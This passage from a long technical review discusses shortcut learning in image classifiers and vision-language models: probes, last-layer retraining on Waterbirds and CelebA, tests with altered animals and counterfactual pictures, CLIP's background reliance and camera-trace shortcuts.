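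The diffusion model may have had an advantage in this comparison because it worked on pictures compressed by a program that had been trained on other images. When Li and colleagues replaced that program with a simple statistical method fitted only to the benchmark, the Waterbirds score fell to 61.7%, still almost twice the score of standard training. Larger ordinary networks did not close the gap, so the diffusion model's size probably doesn't explain it.

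Generative classifiers do not always outperform ordinary ones. In a simulation with a very reliable core feature, a simple generative classifier almost ignored the shortcut feature after 16 training examples, while an ordinary one needed thousands. With a noisier core feature, the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data. Li and colleagues also say that classifying pictures this way currently takes an impractical amount of computation, since each picture requires many runs of the network.

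### When a shortcut feature is worth using

Removing a shortcut usually lowers average accuracy somewhat. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, standard training averaged 97.3% and group DRO 93.5%, weighted by the training mix. Which method is better depends on how often bird and background conflict in use. Standard training was right on about 98.6% of pictures where they agreed and 73% where they conflicted, while group DRO scored at least 91.4% in every group. These figures imply that standard training makes fewer errors overall until about a fifth of the pictures are conflict examples, four times the share in the training set. Below that share, a birdwatcher who wants the most correct labels might reasonably prefer the network that uses the background, but someone who mainly needs to find waterbirds on land would not.

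*Invariant Risk Minimization* includes an example that shows how much a non-causal feature can improve predictions. A quantity Y equals its cause X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and a second measurement X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. The paper favours predicting Y from X₁ alone, because no other rule stays accurate under arbitrary changes to X₂. But with σ² = 10, this rule has a mean squared error of 10, compared with 0.91 for the best rule that uses both inputs.

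The second rule is not invariant, since the ideal weights on X₁ and X₂ change with σ². But a moderate change does little harm. If σ² doubles to 20 and the rule keeps its old weights, its error rises only to 0.99, while the invariant rule's error rises to 20. The invariant rule is better only if the link between X₂ and Y breaks down badly, for example if a faulty instrument always reported a million.

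Eastwood and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* that a model need not discard unstable features, whose link to the label changes between environments. Their method first predicts labels in a new environment from the stable features alone, then uses these predictions as provisional labels to learn how the unstable features relate to the label there. The model can then count grass as evidence for a cow, or against one if the link has reversed. The provisional labels contain mistakes, but Eastwood and colleagues prove that they are good enough if the stable and unstable features are independent of each other within each class. The method also needs a collection of unlabelled pictures from the new environment, so it cannot help a model classify the first picture from that environment.

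## Probes: features that are present but not used

When a network labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, it may never have learned to recognise the bird, or its internal activations may identify the bird while its last layer relies more on the background. In the second case, the network needs only new weights in its last layer, which take far less data and computation to train than the new features it would need in the first.

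### How a probe works

ResNet-50 turns each picture into a list h of 2,048 numbers, and its last layer computes a score as a weighted sum of them, w·h. To probe for a feature, a researcher freezes the network, records h for many pictures and trains a separate set of weights v, the probe, so that v·h predicts the feature. If the probe does well on new pictures, a weighted sum of the numbers in h is enough to recover the feature.

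A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Suppose h has only two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background. With w = (0, 1), the network's answer depends entirely on the background, but a probe with v = (1, 0) still identifies every bird.

A probe can also succeed even if the network has learned nothing about the feature. Hermann and Lampinen drew large letters made up of small copies of another letter. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified each of the two letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by guessing. A probe's score on a trained network therefore means little unless it is compared with the score on an untrained one.

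Correlated features can also mislead a probe. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICON Decomposition* that if a medical model relies on a patient's sex, a probe may wrongly indicate that the model also relies on income or body mass index. Similarly, a bird probe trained and tested on the ordinary Waterbirds mixture could score 95% from the background alone, so the probe's own data should contain every combination of bird and background equally often.

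### Removing the background

Kirichenko and colleagues first tested their Waterbirds networks without a probe. They put the test birds on a plain grey background and measured worst-group accuracy again:

| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
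| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained with a perfect correlation misclassified most of the images in its worst group, but when the background was removed, it did almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. So most of its errors on ordinary pictures were not caused by an inability to recognise birds.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which helps explain this result. If the bird contributes 2 points towards the right label and the background 3 towards the wrong one, the network gets the picture wrong by 1 point, but it gets the same bird right by 2 points when the background is removed.

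They also reversed the task, so that the network had to label the background and the bird became the shortcut feature. With a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. With a 100% correlation, it was 36.1% and 92.7%. The bird misled these networks about as much as the background had misled the others. This seems to conflict with the idea that backgrounds are always more available than birds. The clearest support for that idea came from experiments on a network trained from scratch, whereas these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which has many categories of birds.

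### Retraining the last layer

If the features are already there, new weights should be enough to fix the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues call their procedure deep feature reweighting:

1. Train a network in the standard way on the ordinary training set.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take pictures that the network has not trained on, and keep equal numbers from every group. On Waterbirds this leaves about 500.
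4. Run them through the frozen network, record the 2,048 activations for each one, and rescale every activation to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
5. Train a new last layer on these numbers by logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with log loss. Repeat this on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

With labels y of +1 or −1, the new layer minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−y_i (w·h_i + b))) + λ Σ |w_j|

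The second term penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This matters because there are about four times as many activations as pictures. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with average accuracy in brackets. The group DRO figures come from earlier work.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
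|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% (98.1%) | 46.9% (95.3%) |
| Standard training, new last layer | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |

Retraining one layer performs about as well as a method that trains the whole network with group labels. Retraining needs group labels only for the held-out pictures. However, it trains on those pictures, while most other methods use them only to choose settings.

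Balancing the groups is essential because a new last layer can learn the shortcut just as the old one did. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on training pictures balanced only by class, worst-group accuracy was 74.5% on Waterbirds and 52.9% on CelebA.

The choice of pictures for retraining the last layer also matters. Reusing a balanced subset of the training set gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. The researchers then left the rare groups out of the first stage of training and used those pictures only to retrain the last layer. Worst-group accuracy barely changed on Waterbirds (89.9%) but rose to 89.0% on CelebA. This is probably because a network that has already fitted the rare pictures produces different activations for them than for new pictures of the same kind, so a last layer retrained on them transfers badly.

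### What the other repair methods change

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested whether methods such as group DRO teach a network better features or mainly find better weights for its last layer, by retraining that layer after each method. On Waterbirds, retraining raised the score of standard training from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no method's features beat those of standard training by more than 1 to 2 points. On most datasets, retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that group DRO had already found nearly the best last-layer weights.

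Retraining only the last layer has limits, however. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with an ImageNet network, using pictures repainted in the style of paintings. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. A network with all its layers trained on such pictures reached a shape bias of 81.4%, so some of the preference for texture must lie in the earlier layers.

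*HullProbe* (2026) also found that ship classifiers still relied on a shortcut after last-layer retraining. The researchers made the hull a shortcut feature that matched the label in 90% of the training pictures, while the structure above the deck was the core feature. They measured reliance by swapping hulls between pictures. When they swapped in a hull that the network had never seen, last-layer retraining reduced measured reliance by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12.

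### When the core feature is missing

Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored a photograph entirely when a digit above it gave the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe. The top half of each picture showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. They trained a ResNet-20 from random weights with the top half matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the pictures.

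When the two halves were perfectly correlated, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three kinds of picture. The probe still recovered the bottom half well for digits and clothing, but did badly on cars and trucks, which are harder to classify. At correlations of 95% and 99%, it did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network only on the top digits, then retrained its last layer to classify the bottom halves. This control reached 92.5% accuracy on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles, although it had learned its features without seeing a bottom half. When the correlation was perfect, the original network clearly beat the control only on 7s and 9s, where it reached 99%. The original network's success on clothing is therefore not evidence that it had learned anything about clothes, since features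 that detect the strokes of a 0 or a 1 apparently also help tell coats from dresses.

An experiment with coloured digits shows the effect of the correlation in more detail. There were five classes, each with its own usual colour:

| Colour matches the class in | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
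| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained the standard way on data without the correlation scored 94.5%. When the correlation was 95%, nearly all of the lost accuracy came from the last layer. When it was 100%, retraining the last layer raised accuracy only to 77.3%, about 17 points short, so the earlier layers had also learned less about the digits' shapes. Even the 77.3% may overstate what training contributed, since a network with random weights also preserves some information about shape.

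### Why other experiments found suppression

Hermann and Lampinen found that when shape and colour were perfectly correlated in their images, training made shape harder to decode from some layers of AlexNet than it had been before training. In their experiments with binary strings, a probe could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. A probe could still decode individual digits with about 80% accuracy, even from a part of the string that did not predict the label. The network had therefore kept information about the digits that make up the hard feature without combining them.

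Several differences between the experiments explain most of the disagreement.

**The strength of the correlation.** Conflict examples, where the spurious and core features disagree, leave some error that only the core feature can remove. There are no such examples when the two features always agree. This fits the results on the stacked pictures, where the core feature was easy to decode at a 99% correlation but sometimes wasn't at 100%.

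Features that detect one handwritten digit also help detect others, but a network that reads one position in a string does not need to compute an XOR of other positions. In the string task, the harder XOR feature disappeared even though the easy single-position feature was often an imperfect predictor, so the correlation alone cannot explain that result.

**Pretraining.** Hermann and Lampinen started from random weights. The Waterbirds networks started from ImageNet, with features for birds already in place.

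Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, add a fourth condition, which is how noisy the core feature is. They analyse a two-layer linear network in which each feature predicts the label with some random error. If σ_c² is the variance of the core feature's error and σ_s² that of the shortcut feature's, the lowest training error comes from giving the core feature a share

α = σ_s² / (σ_c² + σ_s²)

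of the weight. Standard training therefore learns a mixture of the two. If the shortcut feature's variance is four times the core feature's, α is 0.8. The theorem says that after long training and a new last layer, the test error is at most 1.25 times the best possible. With the variances reversed, α is 0.2. The new last layer then has to amplify a weak core signal, and it amplifies noise from the shortcut feature along with it.

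Waterbirds is an easy case by this standard, because the bird determines the label exactly and the background mismatches the label 5% of the time. Ye and colleagues also ran stacked-picture experiments with noisy labels, starting from ImageNet weights. When the core feature was noisier than the shortcut feature, training made the network's features worse for last-layer retraining. The hard feature in Hermann and Lampinen's strings was also noisy, matching the label only 90% of the time, but a theory of linear networks cannot be used to estimate how much this noise contributed to the failure to learn an XOR.

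### How much ImageNet already supplied

To find out where the bird features came from, Kirichenko and colleagues left out one stage of training at a time. The figures are worst-group accuracies after last-layer retraining:

| Training of the earlier layers | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The benchmark only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

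On Waterbirds, a network that had never trained on the benchmark was within about 4 points of one that had. A network trained only on the benchmark did little better than chance on its worst group, probably because 4,795 pictures are too few to learn to recognise birds. The Waterbirds result therefore mainly shows that standard training does not destroy features the network already had. It is weak evidence that a network learns a core feature while relying on a shortcut.

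CelebA gives better evidence for that. Starting from random weights, standard training reached 39.8% accuracy on blond men, the worst group, and training a new last layer raised this to 85.0%. The network had learned enough about hair colour to classify most blond men correctly, although its original last layer got most of them wrong.

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds comparison with other networks. A ResNet-50 scored 88.2% before training on Waterbirds and 92.9% after. ConvNeXt Large, first trained on the larger version of ImageNet, scored 94.0% before and 94.3% after. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a training method improves features, since a network can beat the previous best results without training its feature layers on the dataset.

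They then trained 78 models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, with different designs and kinds of pretraining. After last-layer retraining, the models with the best ordinary accuracy also had the best worst-group accuracy. The top scores were 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, both from ConvNeXt models. Vision transformers and convolutional networks followed the same trend.

Before retraining, the relationship was much less regular. On Waterbirds, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their average accuracy. Better pretraining gives a network better features, but standard training may still give those features too little weight.

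Chest X-rays are a partial exception. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks to detect a collapsed lung, with the chest tube as the shortcut feature, and often could not improve the networks by retraining the last layer. They suggest that the networks were already weighting the features well. The networks may instead not have extracted the subtler signs of a collapsed lung, in which case reweighting the features would not help.

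### Strong signals and important signals

Researchers often judge how important a feature is by how much of the variation in a network's activations it explains. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024) show that this measure overstates the importance of easy features. They trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs, so neither could replace the other. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

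The measure was the share of variance that a feature explains:

R² = 1 − (variation left after predicting the activations from the feature) / (total variation)

The network identified both features perfectly on new examples, but the easy one explained far more of the variance. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters that corresponded only to the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two directions, accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance, and recovered only when they kept at least four. Someone looking at the plot could easily conclude that the network had never learned the hard feature.

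This differs from a probe's accuracy, which could be perfect for both features. But it affects probes and new last layers too. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the same activations to predict a label that both features indicated equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. The bias is not universal. In some picture experiments, shape explained more of a ResNet's variance than colour did, even though the network learned colour faster.

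To check that these activations affected the network's answers, the researchers changed them by adding or subtracting a multiple of the average difference between activations with and without a feature. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change, even though it explained less of the variance.

### Testing reliance by intervention

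Intervening on a shortcut feature can show whether a network uses it or merely represents it. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) used an automated search to find visual patterns in a network that had learned a shortcut, then looked for the same patterns in a network trained without the shortcut. The patterns were still separable from others in the second network, so finding them with a probe would not show which network relied on the shortcut. Weakening the patterns through targeted interventions did change what the predictions relied on, which is direct evidence of use that a probe alone cannot provide.

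Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use a related test to trace where a cue has its effect. They run a network on a picture and on a copy without the cue, such as a Waterbirds picture with its background changed. At one layer, they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, then let the network finish. The result is

W = (original score − score after the replacement) / (original score − score for the copy)

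If the original score is 5, the copy scores 2 and the replacement gives 2.6, then W is 0.8, which means the replacement has undone 80% of the cue's effect.

W is high in early layers but drops sharply in later ones, because the cue's influence has spread to activations at other locations. A low W therefore does not mean that the network has stopped using the cue. Wang and Lu warn that a correction at a fixed late layer may change the final answer without removing the dependence built up in earlier layers. This may be relevant to the reliance that remains after last-layer retraining.

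### Is an unused feature a missing ability?

The probe results count against a simple version of the limitation framing, in which a network relies on a spurious feature, such as the background, because it cannot recognise the core feature, such as the bird. That explanation is mostly false for pretrained networks on Waterbirds and, on CelebA, even for networks trained from scratch. It remains plausible for the stacked cars and trucks under a perfect correlation, and for the XOR task, where probes found little sign of the core feature.

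The network classifies most of these pictures correctly after a developer retrains only its last layer on pictures whose backgrounds are unrelated to their labels. In the original training set, the background matched the label in 95% of pictures. A defender of the limitation framing could reply that weighting features correctly is also an ability, and that a network which represents the bird but relies on the background still fails. That is fair as a description of performance, but in these cases the shortcut is better evidence of how training weighted the available features than of which features the network could learn.

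## Whether larger and multimodal models still take shortcuts

If shortcuts reflect something that models cannot yet do, as the limitation framing suggests, larger models trained on more data should take fewer of them. Most of the networks described so far learned from labelled photographs, often about a million or fewer. Many current models learn from pictures and text collected across the web. These include vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words.

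A larger model that fails less often on existing tests for shortcuts may rely less on shortcut features in general, or it may rely on different ones that those tests don't include. Higher scores alone don't show which is true.

### Easy questions for the newest models

The newest models make few mistakes on simple questions about pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, some with pictures and some with only text. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

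These figures probably understate how well the models do on easy questions in general. The exam's questions come in families of four, and the exam excluded any first question that five earlier models had all answered correctly in each of four tries.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. But a perception error alone is not evidence of a shortcut. For example, one question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. A model could get this wrong by overlooking a wisp of steam, by miscounting, or by relying on the usual association between coffee and steam. Only the last would be a shortcut, and a wrong count is not enough to tell which error occurred.

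The drop from about 97% to 85.8% is not evidence of shortcuts either, because a model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random would get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The five best models also got at least one answer right in every family of questions.

Some visual failures look much more like a missing ability than a shortcut. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set tasks that require looking at many places in turn, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, compared with 96.1% for people. Both models have since had successors. A model has no familiar answer to fall back on when a drawing contains an arbitrary number of regions, so a shortcut is not an obvious explanation.

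### Animals with an extra leg

A picture of a wolf with five legs is a conflict example, because the number of legs shown differs from what general knowledge about wolves suggests. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals (23 birds and 68 mammals) and checked the results by hand. Five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, counted the legs correctly in an average of 2.1% of these pictures, though they made no mistakes on a set of unaltered ones. The researchers also altered logos, flags, chessboards and other subjects. Across all seven subjects, accuracy averaged 17.1%, and 75.7% of the answers matched the familiar version of the subject.

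*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) separates familiar wrong answers from other mistakes. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Type of question | Original pictures: correct | Altered pictures: correct | Altered pictures: familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Whether something is present | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
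| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |

The counting row is the most informative because almost all of GPT-5's wrong answers were the familiar number. If the model had only counted badly, its errors should have been spread over several numbers. A question with two possible answers, as in Waterbirds, can't show this difference because it has only one wrong answer. GPT-5 did better on the altered industrial pictures than on the originals, so familiarity does not override the picture in every domain.

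*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this even more directly, by giving a small Qwen model 197 pairs of pictures, each made up of a normal picture and a copy that differed only in the edit. The model answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it repeated its original answer after the edit.

When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the images, average accuracy across the seven subjects rose from 17.1% to 38.1%, and the share of familiar answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Both results suggest that recognising the subject triggers the familiar answer.

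In the two model families that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger models gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. Larger models may have learned more about what wolves look like, which would make the shortcut easier to take.

### Whether the models can count the legs

Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the models' vision encoders, and it recovered the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy. The encoders therefore contained this information, although the rest of the model might not have been able to use it.

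Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave models example pictures with correct answers in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5" and a two-legged parrot labelled "2", without changing any weights. A few examples should not help much if a model cannot count legs, but they might make it count if it can do so and normally relies on what it knows about the animal instead.

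The test covered counting, colour, the shape of traffic signs, the direction an object faces, and the relative position of objects. It used 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered or unusual ones that conflicted with expectations. The examples were balanced so that each answer appeared equally often. With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on the conflicting pictures but only 2.9 on the ordinary ones. If the model had mainly learned the answer format from the examples, it should have improved noticeably on both kinds.

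Five models of about 30 billion weights each all improved on the full set of pictures:

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 69.9% | 79.6% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 49.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 44.1% | 74.5% |

Wang, Wu and colleagues describe a model's answer as a mixture of different ways of reaching it. With two ways, recalling the usual number and counting the visible legs, this becomes

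P(correct) = P(recall) · P(correct | recall) + P(count) · P(correct | count)

Suppose counting is right 80% of the time, and recall is always right on ordinary animals and always wrong on altered ones. A model that counts in 20% of cases scores 16% on altered animals and 96% on ordinary ones. If examples lead it to count in 60% of cases, it scores 48% and 88%. The model gains 32 points on altered animals and loses 8 on ordinary ones without getting any better at counting. The 32-billion-weight Qwen3-VL's changes on the counting task were close to these, a gain of 32.6 points and a loss of 7.0.

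The smaller Qwen3-VL models gained less, and their gains were less specific to the conflicting pictures. Examples also helped little where the visual ability was weak or absent. These failures therefore come from both a preference for the familiar answer and a lack of visual ability.

Vo and colleagues had found that examples of altered animals did not help, and that some models produced output that questioned the examples. The two studies used different models and examples, and either difference could explain why their results disagree. Models may also be less likely to treat a larger number of balanced examples as a mistake.

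Giving the familiar answer can also be reasonable. Suppose one animal picture in 10,000 shows an extra leg, and a model miscounts legs 5% of the time, always by one too many. If it counts five legs on a wolf, the chance that the wolf has five is only about 0.2%, so "four" is the better guess. In a test where half the animals have an extra leg, the same count would be right about 95% of the time. Examples in the prompt may work partly by indicating which of these situations applies. This explanation fits the generalisation framing, since the shortcut follows from what was common in training, but the familiar answer is still wrong for a user whose picture does show an extra leg.

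### Errors collected from ordinary questions

Few people need to count the legs of a five-legged wolf. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead looked for shortcuts behind errors on existing tests of vision-language models:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. GPT-4o itself then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of them. In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy although the sun is shining.
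3. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all of them.
4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the cue than without it. This left 124 questions, each with its original picture and the ten generated pictures that contain the cue.

The comparison in the third step distinguishes SpuriVerse from a collection of hard questions, but its 30-point threshold is not very strict. With ten pictures on each side, 30 points is a difference of three pictures, and each question had three chances to pass, one for each model. A few of the 124 cues may have passed by luck.

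None of the 15 models in the study scored above 37.9% on the original pictures, where guessing would give 40.7%. The scores are low partly because the questions were chosen from those GPT-4o had answered wrong. On randomly chosen questions from the same sources, the 15 models scored between 64% and 85%. On the generated pictures with the cue, o4-mini scored highest, at 51.5%. All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest models.

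GPT-4o did somewhat better when the researchers warned it that the picture might contain misleading features and asked it to describe them first, then answer without relying on them. Its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 80.5% to 78.6%. Asking it to reason step by step, without a warning, raised accuracy on the original pictures only to 25.0%.

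Further training had a larger effect. Yang, Lee and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the cues and tested it on other cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but fell by about 14 points on ordinary questions. They suggest that models learned to ignore misleading cues in general, and that ordinary performance depends partly on shortcuts. The model may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That answer is usually wrong in SpuriVerse, so this rule would itself be a shortcut, and it would also explain the loss on ordinary questions. The test covered only about 25 cues, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

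### Asking for shape or texture

A prompt can also tell a model which cue to use. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested vision-language models on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the kind that had earlier revealed texture bias in ImageNet networks. By default, the models relied more on shape than on texture. They gave more texture answers when asked to identify the texture, so they had access to both cues.

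The researchers also used a program to search for effective prompts. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1, these prompts increased texture answers more than the handwritten ones did, and increased shape answers about as much. The researchers still conclude that language alone does not fundamentally change which cue a model relies on.

A single shape-bias score is harder to interpret for a vision-language model than for an ordinary classifier because it depends on the prompt as well as the model. A developer may get a different score by changing the prompt. Some unwanted answers also come from unclear requests. If a picture has a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, for example, the right label depends on whether the request is about shape or texture.

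### CLIP and the choice of test pictures

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, inspired much of the hope that scale would remove shortcuts. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million captioned pictures. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each category and chooses the closest match, so it can label ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet.

On variants of ImageNet such as sketches, CLIP kept much more of its accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet did. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), this robustness disappeared when researchers trained CLIP on ImageNet pictures with captions, so it came from the training data rather than the captions. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP was robust because its web training pictures resembled the test pictures. Removing the most similar pictures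 from the training set left most of the robustness intact.

Some early studies tested shortcut features more directly. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the pictures in each ImageNet category by how strongly they showed the usual cues. CLIP did better on the pictures with the weakest cues than its accuracy on the other pictures would predict. Most of this advantage disappeared when researchers trained a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet. Neuhaus and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks were generally less vulnerable to harmful features such as the bird feeder. They also found that fine-tuning on ImageNet undid part of the benefit of a larger training set.

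CLIP still used backgrounds. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), it recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that the favourable comparisons were unfair because researchers had designed the test sets around the shortcuts of ImageNet networks. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only pictures that ResNet-50 networks got wrong. Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test set, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's own shortcuts. It divides photographs of 45 kinds of animal into those with common backgrounds and those with plausible but unusual ones, which the researchers chose to expose CLIP's dependence on backgrounds.

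Wang, Lin and colleagues found that CLIP models did notably worse on images with unusual backgrounds, whichever of two large web datasets they were trained on. Networks trained on ImageNet were affected much less. Larger CLIP models and better training data reduced the drop.

The choice of test pictures can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose models A and B are tested on 100 backgrounds and each fails on ten, five of which are the same. Both score 90% overall. On a test set made from A's ten failures, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. On one made from B's failures, the scores are reversed. Each test set shows that one model fails on some backgrounds the other handles, but neither shows which model relies on backgrounds more.

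CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has shortcuts the older tests missed, but it is poor evidence that CLIP relies on shortcuts more than ImageNet networks do. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) adds that relying on backgrounds cannot be the only reason for the drop. Photographs of animals in unusual places may differ in other ways, such as how large or visible the animal is.

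In *From What to How* (2025), scale and training on captions reduced some of CLIP's shortcuts but introduced at least one other. CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than classifiers with an ordinary last layer, and larger versions did better still. But it did much worse with ambiguous labels, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing in the picture. Training on captions can teach a model to match a picture to a word printed in it, which training on ImageNet is less likely to do.

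### Traces of the camera

Large models use some shortcut features that people cannot see. A camera's lens, sensor and software leave faint patterns in a photograph, as does JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to shrink the file. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 vision encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use.

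The researchers first trained probes to identify the camera's manufacturer from those numbers. People may use certain cameras for birds and others for parties, so the researchers covered the central 95% of each photograph to hide its subject. They also never split a photographer's pictures between the training and test sets. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11.1% of the time. The probes scored above 20% for every encoder trained on captions, and above 30% for some.

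To test whether the trace affects an encoder's results, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph (the query), an encoder had to find its partner in a collection by similarity. Some encoders almost always found the partner when the other pictures in the collection came from the partner's type of camera. Accuracy could fall below 85% when the other pictures came from the query's type of camera, because the trace made them look more similar to the query.

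Ramos and colleagues tested how the traces of JPEG compression affect classification by labelling each test picture according to its most similar training pictures. Accuracy rose when only the training pictures of the correct category shared the test picture's compression settings, and fell when only those of other categories did. When they assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. The trace therefore does most harm when it is related to the category, as a hospital's scanner was related to pneumonia.

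Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues investigated why encoders learn these traces in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). They suspected that the traces help predict labels and captions during training. For example, in a large web collection, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

To test this, they recompressed the ImageNet training pictures with 22 JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each category and varied the share of the category's pictures that used it, giving the rest a random setting. As that share grew, a ResNet-50 encoded the compression more strongly and relied on it more when classifying pictures. Its accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link between setting and category, and fell on ordinary ones once the link was strong. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, which the researchers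 had not linked to the categories, so it had apparently learned to use faint patterns in general.

In a second experiment, the researchers took three sets of 6.4 million captioned web pictures and used real camera data to measure how closely the camera and its settings were related to the topic of the caption. Their measure, Cramér's V, is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, and the values for the three sets were 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Of the encoders trained in the same way as CLIP, those trained on the set with the highest value were the most easily misled by the camera. The three sets also differed somewhat in their mix of topics, so this is weaker evidence than the JPEG experiment, where only the compression changed.

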